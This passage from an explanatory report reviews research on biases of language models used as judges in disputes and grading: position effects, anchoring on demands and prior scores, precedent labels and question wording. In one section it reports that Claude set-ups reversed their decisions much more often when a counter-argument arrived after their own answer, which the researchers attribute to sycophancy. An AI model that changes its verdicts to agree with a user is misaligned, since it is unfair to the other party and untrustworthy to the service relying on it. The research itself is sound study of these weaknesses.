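Mistral Small 3.2 consistently favored the party presented second, which won 65% of the time, compared with 35% for the party presented first. If a complaints service using this model always put the claimant's statement first, a builder claiming payment for a kitchen would start at a serious disadvantage.

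GPT-5-nano treated the two positions almost equally on average, but the winner changed in 58% of the 116 pairs when the parties were swapped. Deciding each case by coin toss would change the winner in about half the pairs, and with a sample this small, 58% is not reliably different from that. Randomising the order would not help a party before this judge, because neither position has a consistent advantage.

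Suttle and Lillis write that eight set-ups had a significant position bias, but their published figures support only seven. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro with the larger reasoning budget. That model was no longer available for the swap test, so they ran both orders on Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. The first party won 51.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions, which is no evidence of bias (p = 0.743).

Seven is probably too few, because the statistical test was weak. It treats every decision as a separate coin toss, including those in pairs where the same party won twice. Those pairs always split evenly between the positions, so including them makes a preference for one position harder to detect. Only flips, the pairs where the winner changed with the order, show which position the judge favoured. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, the percentages imply 21 flips, of which 18 favoured the second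 position and three the first. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.2% of the time, whereas the published p-value is 0.057.

Counting only the flips, about 12 of the 20 set-ups lean significantly towards one position, and all four Claude set-ups lean towards the second. These tests are approximate because the pairs come from only 15 cases. With 20 set-ups, one false positive would also be normal at the usual 5% threshold.

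The main experiment contains another hint of position bias, but it is harder to interpret. When the advocates had seen only the facts, Magistral Small significantly preferred one party in eight of the 15 cases, and each time it was the second party. Suttle and Lillis first say the order in that experiment was random, but later say the side that won the real appeal always came first. If the real winner always came first, a preference for the first party might reflect agreement with the court. The swap test avoids this problem because it includes both orders of every case.

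### Order or ordinary randomness

Some of the flips must be noise, but Suttle and Lillis did not rerun identical prompts containing the arguments. As a control, they measured how consistently each model decided the same cases without arguments. In almost all set-ups, order changed the result substantially more than this inconsistency did, so they concluded that order was responsible.

Their comparison favours that conclusion because it uses the lowest possible noise floor, 1 − c, where c is the average share of runs that gave a model's usual answer. This minimum applies to a model that is certain in some cases and gives each of two answers half the time in the rest. The maximum is 2c(1 − c), which applies to a model that is equally inconsistent in every case.

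When the prompt contained no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree 3% to 6% of the time. Its flip rate was 18%, which is too high for that noise to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger budget gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree 8% to 15% of the time. Its flip rate was 11%, so all its flips could be noise.

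The flip rate exceeds the upper limit in 15 of the 20 set-ups, though only negligibly for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. It is below the limit for both versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, Qwen3-32B without reasoning and Magistral Small.

These limits assume that a model's answers vary as much without arguments as with them. Two good opposing arguments might make the model less certain, which would raise the true noise floor. The models may also have changed between runs. For every model except Gemini, the reversed prompts were run in a later experiment than the originals, and providers sometimes update hosted models without notice.

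The direction of the flips is better evidence because random disagreement should favour each position equally often. On the first comparison, noise alone could explain Magistral's flip rate, but 33 of its 44 flips favoured the second position, so order almost certainly affected it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 13 flips under each budget, split eight to five both times, and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning had 16, split eleven to five. For these three set-ups, neither comparison gives good evidence of an order effect. An effect could still exist if order helps the first party in some cases and the second party in others.

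A proper control would repeat each full prompt many times in each order. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, came close to this with models that grade answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question, but the median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so a few questions accounted for most of the disagreement. But Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across the 50 runs, so the disagreement may include order effects as well as noise.

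### When only one side speaks

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge, and its verdicts changed most often when the order of the parties was swapped. Suttle and Lillis suspected that it resisted the better advocate only because it could not recognise the better argument, so they tested this by removing one of the advocates.

Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal issue alone. It then received one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the opposite result. In one version, the argument came in a fresh prompt that did not mention the earlier decision. In the other, it came as a reply in the same conversation, directly after the model's own answer. These are the shares of trials in which the model changed its decision:

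| Judge set-up | Fresh prompt | After its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% |

GPT-5-nano followed a single argument 82% of the time, which fits the suspicion that it cannot weigh two arguments against each other. GPT-5.1 also had low persuadability in the main experiment, but a one-sided argument rarely changed its decision, so it seems to have already favored one side. The two models would look similar if they were tested only with opposing advocates.

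Suttle and Lillis expected a model's earlier answer to act as an anchor and make the model less likely to change its decision. This happened with the GPT models and the larger open-weight models (those that anyone can download). But the four Claude set-ups changed their decisions 31 to 59 percentage points more often when they could see their earlier answers.

Suttle and Lillis suggest that the cause is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user, which models can acquire when developers train them to be helpful. This is plausible, because a user who answers a decision with a counter-argument appears to disagree with it. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the argument from the effect of signalling dissatisfaction. A reply that only asked the model to check its answer would show how often it changes its decision without any argument.

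When one prompt contains both advocates' arguments, the model has no single user's opinion to agree with. If a complaints service sent a draft decision to the losing party and pasted the objections into the same conversation, the model would then have one party's opinion to agree with, and the losing party would gain an advantage.

### The order of evidence in Chinese civil cases

An older study, *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), varied the order of the evidence instead of the parties' arguments. The researchers collected 657 civil cases from Chinese courts of first instance. Models read the plaintiff's claims and a list of the evidence, predicted which facts the court would find, and then predicted whether it would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. Where both sides had submitted evidence, the researchers ran the case once with the plaintiff's evidence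 last and once with the defendant's last.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models favour the party whose evidence comes last. When the defendant's evidence moved to the end, their six models predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 8.8% of cases on average, up from 6.0%, and a complete win in 17.5%, down from 19.2%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 22, 2024 version) accounts for nearly all of the change in losses. It predicted a complete loss in 1.8% of cases with the plaintiff's evidence last and in 18.4% with the defendant's last. The average for the other five models rose only from 6.8% to 6.9%. GPT-4o (May 13, 2024) predicted slightly fewer losses when the defendant came last, although it also predicted fewer complete wins. The same version had shown a strong recency effect in the Polish cases, so the effect of order there was a poor guide to its effect here.

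Claude's accuracy also depended on the order, rising from 40% to 50% when the defendant's evidence came last. Plaintiffs lost 17.2% of these cases, and this order happened to bring the share of losses Claude predicted close to that figure. This doesn't make the order neutral, and it might make predictions worse on a set of cases where plaintiffs rarely lose.

### Position bias in models that grade texts

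Far more evidence on position effects comes from models that compare two pieces of writing, usually answers from other models. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) included position among 12 biases of such graders and tested for it by swapping the two answers. Grading differs from deciding a lawsuit because a grader looks for the better text, while a judge may have to rule for the party whose advocate wrote the worse one. Many graders can also declare a tie, which a court usually cannot.

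In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the sampling noise, and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model had the largest bias of all 21, although it was almost perfectly consistent when given the same prompt again.

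By the same measure, GPT-5-nano's position bias in the split appeals was only 1.3 points, despite its flip rate of 58%.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reporting the two kinds of flip separately. Across 12 graders, the answer shown first won in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the answer shown second did so in 4.2%. The verdict stayed the same in 64.8%, so roughly another 16% changed between a win and a tie. The graders differed widely. The answer shown first won both times in 45.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's comparisons but in only 1.0% of GPT-5's, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the answer shown second.

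The same model can favour the first position on one task and the second on another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. But when Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had it compare summaries at temperature 0 in *BayesJudge*, order affected the verdict in 329 comparisons, and it chose the second summary both times in 273 of them and the first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stronger bias, choosing the second summary both times in 794 of 908 such comparisons and the first both times in one. Haiku also favoured the second position in the split appeals, but Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. A court could not safely assume that a model's position bias on one kind of text would hold for another.

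Newer models are not clearly free of the problem. *mimeo* (2026) reports small exploratory tests, with ties allowed, in which Claude Opus 5 kept between 54% and 88% of its verdicts after a swap, depending on the question and the experiment, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro kept between 54% and 79%. Some of the changes may be random or involve ties, so these figures are not directly comparable with the flip rates for the split appeals.

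Order matters most in close comparisons. *FrontierFinance* (2026) describes a swap test in which a panel of three models graded 20,000 pairs of finance queries. Swapping the order changed the panel's winner in 28% of the pairs it had called close, 11% of those it had called clear and 2% of those it had called very clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging alone, changed its winner in 11% of all pairs, compared with 16% to 18% in the split appeals.

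In tests by Norman and colleagues, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. Suttle and Lillis used only appeals on which judges had disagreed, so their flip rates are probably higher than a service would see across routine complaints, many of which have an obvious answer.

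## Numbers and earlier decisions as anchors for models

In one experiment, German junior lawyers threw loaded dice to set a prosecutor's demand, and those who threw nine gave a shoplifter a higher sentence than those who threw three. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted this experiment for Jev 1.13.0, a model from TypeSafe AI for fast decisions inside other software. Jev reads a written case and returns a probability for each option on a list, rather than writing an answer.

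A line of text before the shoplifting case gave the sum of two tossed dice. Jev then assessed the sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers averaged the values on the scale, weighting each by the probability Jev gave it. They ran the case 500 times for each sum from 2 to 12, in September and October 2026.

The average sentence was 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9. The difference of 0.30 months gives an anchoring index of 0.05. With the same two numbers, the German lawyers' average rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months, an index of 0.42.

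This comparison may make Jev seem more resistant than it is. The lawyers treated the dice as a prosecutor's demand and had to say whether it was too high or too low, while Jev only read the sum. Jev's probabilities were also spread widely across the possible sentences. Its confidence score, which is near zero when the spread is as wide as that of an even distribution, averaged at most 17.6% for any sum. A wide spread keeps the average near the middle of the scale, so an anchor can move it less.

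Something besides the size of the number also affected the average, which fell from 6.34 to 6.25 months between dice sums of 2 and 3 and rose steadily only from 5 onwards. The drop was far larger than random variation between runs could explain. The researchers used a single case and a single sentence about the dice, so another case file could give a different index.

### The missing experiment

A search of AI preprints found no experiment that varied a party's demand or a statutory cap and then asked a model for an award or a sentence, although law journals may contain one. The closest parallel to a builder's opening demand is a study of price negotiations, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models playing sellers to use anchoring, and found that it influenced models as it influences people. The result may not apply to judges,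 because a buyer who offers more after a high opening price may want a deal, which is not a judge's concern.

The builder's case could supply the missing test. A model would value the kitchen extras from five versions of the same file. One version has no demand, and two have demands of 20,000 and 60,000. The other two each contain one of those numbers, but state that a random generator produced it and that it has nothing to do with the case. The difference between the awards in the two demand versions measures the model's whole response to a demand, and the difference in the two random-number versions measures how much of that response remains when the number gives no reason to change the award. Comparing these awards with the one made without a number shows whether the low anchor lowers awards, the high one raises them, or both.

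A sixth version could mention a statute that caps such awards at 200,000. No plausible valuation comes near that figure, so the cap should have no effect, and any change in the award would be due to anchoring. The prompt would have to ask for a valuation before any legal cap is applied.

The number of runs needed depends on how much a model's awards vary when the prompt is identical. If their standard deviation is 4,000, measuring the gap between two versions to within 1,000 either way, or 0.025 on the anchoring index, takes about 125 runs of each version. More runs would only make the answer for the kitchen dispute more precise. To learn about other disputes, the experimenter would also need many different files.

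An experimenter could test anchoring in criminal sentencing by adding one line, the prosecutor's requested sentence, to a prompt from *LLMs on Trial* (2025). The prompt tells the model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law, to assume that any sentencing factor the case does not mention is absent, and to give the sentence in months. It leaves the number of months empty for life imprisonment and death sentences, so the experimenter would have to count those separately. Otherwise, a high request that turned some fifteen-year sentences into life imprisonment could lower the average number of months even though the sentences became harsher.

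### An earlier score for the same work

There is much more evidence on models that see how someone else judged the item they are judging. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality.

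Each model scored every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a "prior score" to that description, with the score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The researchers did not tell the models that the score was random. They made 192,000 calls, 100 for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature.

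These are the differences between the third condition and the first:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

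For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. The intervals can be wide, such as Claude's (−1.14 to −0.25), because there were few texts, even though there were many calls.

The design does not separate the effect of the number from that of the text around it. The third condition adds a revision notice, an attempt number and a score, and the second removes only some of these. Every prior score was also a failing one, so a model that gave lower scores to any text that had failed before would produce the same results as a model that moved its scores towards the number. A prior score of 4.9 might have raised the scores, but the researchers didn't test one.

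Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 varied only the prior score and gave different results. On a piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score, and it made almost no difference whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27 points, an anchoring index of 0.27. The fitted line for the summary reaches about 4.20 at a prior score of 3.9, close to the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave with no added information. The size of the prior score therefore seems to have mattered for the summary, while for the creative text it seems to have mattered only that there was a failing score.

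### Reviewing a first decision

An appeal court, or a service that reviews complaints, also sees what the first decider concluded. Kapetanovic and colleagues' second experiment is closer to this situation. A company had used a small model to classify messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had checked the results. The small model had been wrong in 222 cases. GPT-4.1 found the correct category in 21.6% of these when it saw no earlier result and in 23.0% when the prompt called the case a revision. When the prompt also included an attempt number and the wrong category, GPT-4.1 found the correct one in 11.3%.

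The small model had judged the other 219 cases correctly. For these, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier result, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly on its own, 17 changed to the false category. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models hardly moved towards false labels under the baseline protocol, but Qwen2.5-7B followed them almost completely under another protocol. How much a wrong decision influences later judgements therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model.

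If a complaints service reviewed its decisions in this way, a customer who had wrongly lost the first time would have about half the normal chance of a correction. But the experiment overstates the general harm of showing reviewers earlier decisions, because every earlier decision in it was wrong. A correct first decision could help the reviewer avoid a mistake, so the net effect depends on how often first decisions are right.

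How much a reviewer should rely on the first decision depends partly on its legal task. In some appeals, a court can overturn a decision only if it finds an error, and it must often respect the trial judge's findings of fact. Such a court should start from the first decision, so a lower rate of reversal may be proper. A reviewer that must decide the case afresh has no such reason to start there, so the service could withhold the first decision until the reviewing model has produced its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise consider leaving out irrelevant information the most direct safeguard.

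Telling the model to ignore the information worked less reliably. With a warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 campaigns was 74.4% whether or not it saw the false category. The same kind of warning did not help with the summary, where the total shift was −0.46 points with the warning and −0.43 without it. An instruction to analyse each criterion separately increased the shift to −0.63 points.

When model judges sit on a panel, one judge's proposed number can anchor the others, because each member sees what the others propose. In a simulated case in *Agents on the Bench* (2024), a judge changes the sentence to 54 months and explains that a lay judge's proposal of 54 months strikes a balance between punishment and education. The number may have acted as an anchor, or the lay judge's reasons may have been persuasive. A controlled test could help separate these explanations by keeping the lay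 judge's reasons the same and changing the proposed number of months.

### Outcomes and facts of past cases

A service can also show a model its past decisions on similar requests from other people. Each past case includes the facts and the recorded decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

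The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including the refund rules of the game shop Steam and the returns policy of the retailer Best Buy, and made up requests under them. They kept 65 borderline requests, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one, two or three of four trial runs. For each request, they wrote six versions with a few details changed. By their reading of the rules, three of the six deserved approval and three denial.

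The model then decided the original request after seeing three of its near-copies as past cases. The prompt recorded all three as approved, recorded all three as denied, or gave no decisions. These are the shares of requests that DeepSeek approved, from 390 decisions for each figure:

| Recorded decisions | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
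| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1%.

Changing the recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised the approval rate by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7 (95% confidence interval 31.3 to 52.0). This is assimilation, a shift toward the earlier decisions. The facts of the other cases had the opposite effect, known as contrast. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial.

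One of the Steam requests illustrates how contrast could arise. A customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, because an update had removed an advertised feature. Steam guarantees refunds only below two hours and reviews other requests individually. In the near-copies that deserved approval, the customers had played for 40 to 90 minutes, so three hours may look long beside them. (This request itself shows no contrast, because DeepSeek hardly ever approved it without an approval on record.)

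In a service with accurate records, the two effects work against each other. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests next to correctly approved cases and 28.7% next to correctly denied ones, a difference of only 15 points. Comparing just these two conditions would show a moderate effect and miss the two larger, opposing effects that produce it. Adding accurate past cases of either kind also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate from 55.1%.

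GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the nine policies, with an effect of 32.7 points for the recorded decisions and −21.0 points for the facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested only on six invented policies, where changing the recorded decisions raised approvals by 30.9 points. Claude saw no past cases without decisions in that test, so the results cannot establish whether contrast also occurs in Claude.

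Yao and colleagues tested whether contrast corrected mistakes, as it might if the approvable cases revealed a real weakness in the request. They had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. If contrast were only a correction, it should have been concentrated in the requests that the people would deny. It was −23.3 points for those requests and −24.6 points for the ones they would approve. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from −25 to 24 points, but the large effect on requests that the people would approve means that contrast often moved DeepSeek away from the human answer.

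The researchers offer two explanations for why a model may approve a request less often when it also sees approvable cases. The comparison may reveal what the request lacks, or strong cases may raise the standard the model applies. An experimenter could separate these explanations by using cases that are approvable under a rule with no bearing on the request. Such cases would reveal no weakness in the request, so only a raised standard would lower approvals.

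### When a past outcome deserves weight

Models may be partly right to follow recorded decisions. For example, Steam's policy leaves a refund request after three hours of play to the reviewer's discretion. If the company has approved several requests just like it, approving this one too would treat customers alike without breaking any written rule. A past outcome is a good reason to decide the same way when the rules leave a point open or the earlier decider had authority to settle it, provided the cases match on the facts that matter under the rules.

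Some of the recorded approvals did not meet this standard. The Steam request had three near-copies that should have been denied. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency that the policy excludes, another had lost the right to one by being banned for cheating, and the third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek refused the original request in all six runs when the prompt recorded these cases as denials, and approved it in all six when the prompt recorded them as approvals, citing "similar past cases" in one answer. At least two of those recorded approvals would have broken the policy, and the prompt had told DeepSeek to decide by applying the written criteria, so it should not have treated the approvals as authority.

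Recorded decisions had less influence when the past cases were less similar, as they should. In a later run, the researchers replaced each request's near-copies with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions then moved approvals by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 for a request's own near-copies. The contrast effect from the past cases' facts shrank from −29.0 to −22.3 points, but this change was not statistically significant. That effect is harder to defend when the past cases concern a different complaint.

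Mistakes in the records can therefore cause further mistakes. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before showing it. By one analysis, this removed most of the effect of deliberately false records, but the checking model also made errors. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the improvement was 31% to 50%, short of their 70% target.

### Which anchors affect which models

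An anchor has little effect on a model that already knows the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median anchoring index of exactly 0 for gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the number it had seen. Naming the anchoring effect in the prompt did not reduce it. According to the paper, though, repeating the anchor may be rational when the prompt contains no other information.

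The builder's case lies between these extremes. A model's training can't supply the cost of the drains in one kitchen, but the file contains receipts and an engineer's report. Demands would probably have the most influence when there is little such evidence.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested more recent models on 50 factual questions. Each anchor was the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, makes a related distinction between plausible and irrelevant anchors and tests them through several "prompt pathways".

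Jhang's anchoring index uses logarithms to compare ratios instead of differences. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 1 means that the estimates also differ by a factor of 2.25. When the anchors were random numbers, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, so its estimates were about 2.2 times as high under the high anchor. gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small averages. These results are encouraging about current models, but only on questions of fact. Jhang had to drop the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because a preliminary check suggested that they could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

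Confidence, as well as knowledge, can protect a model from an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) reports that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A model that resists a demand may therefore still give a poor valuation.

Confidence may also explain why recorded decisions had such a large effect on the refund requests, since the researchers had picked requests on which DeepSeek gave mixed answers. In one test, changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by 11.5 points on the borderline requests but by only 4.0 points on 72 requests outside that selection, most of which DeepSeek always approved or always denied. The past cases in that test were based on requests other than the one being decided, so the results don't show how near-copies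 would affect a clear case.

Jhang notes that Huang and colleagues and Takenami and colleagues both found less anchoring in models built for reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that more deliberation did not reduce anchoring, which was the only bias in that study that ran in the human direction in every model. These findings can both be true because reasoning models may also differ from other models in knowledge and training. Their lower anchoring index therefore does not mean that extra deliberation would help a given model. In the refund experiments, the recorded decisions had an effect of 37.5 points on DeepSeek with reasoning switched on and 55.1 points with it off.

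### Comparing models with people

Researchers report Cohen's d for both people and models, but the values are hard to compare because d divides a shift by the variation within each group. For people, this variation is mostly disagreement between individuals, while for a model it includes variation between runs of the same prompt, which can be tiny. In the meta-analysis of legal experiments on people, the average d was 0.58 for an anchor against no anchor. Among the eight models that scored texts with and without an earlier score, the largest d was 0.71, for Llama-3.2-3B.

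The dice experiments show how misleading comparisons of d can be. The confidence interval for Jev implies that its answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of only about 0.07 months. Its shift of 0.30 months therefore gives a d of about 4, compared with 0.80 for the German lawyers, although their sentences moved eight times as far. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a smaller d than Llama-3.2-3B (0.44 against 0.71), even though its average score fell by almost three times as much.

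The anchoring index is a safer measure because it does not depend on variation within the groups. Jev's index of 0.05 and GPT-4.1's 0.27 on the summary are lower than the 0.42 for the German lawyers and the 0.29 and 0.37 for the law students who saw two opposing demands. However, each model figure comes from a single case or text. Jhang's index is not comparable with these because it is based on ratios and its anchors are close to the true answer.

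Fixed scales also limit how far an anchor can move a decision. A text that would score 4.9 without an anchor can fall by several points but rise by only 0.1, and Jev could not give less than 3 months or more than 9. An award of damages usually has no such upper limit. Near a pass threshold, a small change in score can also have a large effect, as when GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate fell by 14 points.

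No human figure exists for the refund requests, because the three people who judged them saw no past cases. Giving those people the same requests with the past cases the models saw would allow a direct comparison. In the war-crimes appeal, a weak precedent had no detectable effect on federal judges but a strong effect on GPT-4o. Models might therefore follow past decisions more closely than judges do, but this result may not apply to the refund requests, since the precedent was not a near-copy of the appeal and the judges were not refund staff.

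## Rewording the question, the petition and the parties' stories

Adding an earlier score or a past case to the prompt can change a model's decision, and so can describing the same dispute differently. Researchers call the second effect framing, but they use the word for several different things. An operator may reword the question the model has to answer. A party may word its request differently without changing the facts, or tell a more sympathetic story, which usually adds facts.

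The law treats these changes differently. The builder has the same rights whether the prompt ends with "Who should prevail?" or "Which party should win?", so that choice should have no effect. The wording of a petition can matter, because it may determine what the court can order. A party's story can contain a defence, which a judge would be wrong to ignore.

### Rewording the question

In 2024, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He found dictionaries unhelpful, so he asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and discussed their answers in a separate opinion. Lawyers call this use of a language model *generative interpretation*, a term that *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) traces to a 2024 article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman.

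In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (February 2025), Jonathan Choi tested how much such answers depend on phrasing. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), he took five questions from Arbel and Hoffman's work and generated 2,000 rewordings of each, where an earlier test had used 20. The answers depended considerably on the wording, across various models, training methods and ways of processing the output. The large number of rewordings makes the results precise for these five questions, but the sample of questions is too small to show how common the problem is.

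Purushothama and colleagues used far more disputes and far fewer rewordings. They put 138 invented insurance claims to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models. One claim was for a navigation device damaged in a car whose policy covered "accessories". Each claim came in nine versions, including "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" and "do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" Slight changes in format could lead the models to completely different conclusions. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same claims.

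None of the nine versions changed a fact or a term of the policy, so none gave a model a reason to decide differently. But they did not all test wording. Two only reversed the order of the possible answers, which tests position bias. Four others contained "not" or "disagree", so a model might have misread the question. A model that said yes to everything would find John covered in one version and not covered in another, regardless of what the policy said. The people answered only one version of the question, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

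Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that automatic scoring can miss correct answers that use a synonym or paraphrase. When they had a language model assess the answers instead, results varied much less between prompts. This objection applies less to the insurance experiment, in which Purushothama and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first word of the answer. A manual comparison showed that this was more reliable than extracting a verdict from the full text.

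### Separating wording from noise

A model may give different verdicts for two wordings of a question simply because its answers vary between runs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this variation by putting identically worded questions to three models 20 times at temperature 0. The questions came from 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each appeal in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side.

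A question counted as unstable if the 20 answers did not all favour the same party. By this measure, 10.6% of questions were unstable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 22, 2024 version), 43.0% for GPT-4o (November 20, 2024) and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002). The o1 model, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

These percentages overstate the noise floor, because a question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. Even on a question whose 20 answers split evenly between the parties, two runs disagree only about half the time. The noise floor is therefore at most about 5% for Claude, 22% for GPT-4o and 25% for Gemini. The actual figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are probably well below these limits, since many of their unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the majority.

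A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from a model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, the model had to decide whether a restriction went further than necessary, and its answer changed from run to run. A judge could defend either answer, but a party would still object to a verdict that depends on which run the court uses.

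The summaries may have introduced a wording effect. The three main models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers but with the real courts on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summary may have tilted each question towards one side, although they had told it to present both sides with equal strength. Similar training could also explain the agreement. Suttle and Lillis also used o1 to summarise the appeals they studied. An experimenter could test for this wording effect by having several people and models summarise the same judgment, then checking whether the winner depends on who wrote the summary.

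*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from noise for 25 models that grade texts. Using 880 items across four tasks, it compares a model's agreement with itself when the request is reworded and when it stays the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop was 0.181, on the task that asked for a grade on an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057.

As with order effects, rewording can reduce agreement only slightly and still have a large effect on a party. Suppose the builder wins 90% of runs under half the possible wordings and 60% under the other half. Rewording then adds only 4.5 percentage points of disagreement, but it can lower the builder's chance of winning by 30 points. In general, the added disagreement is twice the variance of the win rate across wordings.

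A party who can choose the wording can exploit even rare failures. If 2% of wordings produce the answer a lawyer wants, a lawyer who tries 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The lawyer could then present that wording and its answer to the court as evidence of what a word ordinarily means. The other side could reply by testing many wordings and reporting all the answers.

Even the same question can get different answers when the model changes. Google had replaced Bard, one of the chatbots Newsom used, with Gemini three months before the court published the decision. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman put the same questions to Google's newer models, and the answers did not consistently support the same conclusion. According to Newsom, the chatbots' answers could not have decided the case, so the change did not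 harm the parties.

### The reply from the makers of Arbitrus

A company that sells automated arbitration responded to Choi's experiment. In *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, Kieffaber, Gandall and colleagues (2025) accept that general language models are unreliable judges but argue that their own system, Arbitrus, does not share this fault. They describe Arbitrus as a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of several categories, and report that it gave perfectly consistent answers across all the rewordings in a "mini-Choi test".

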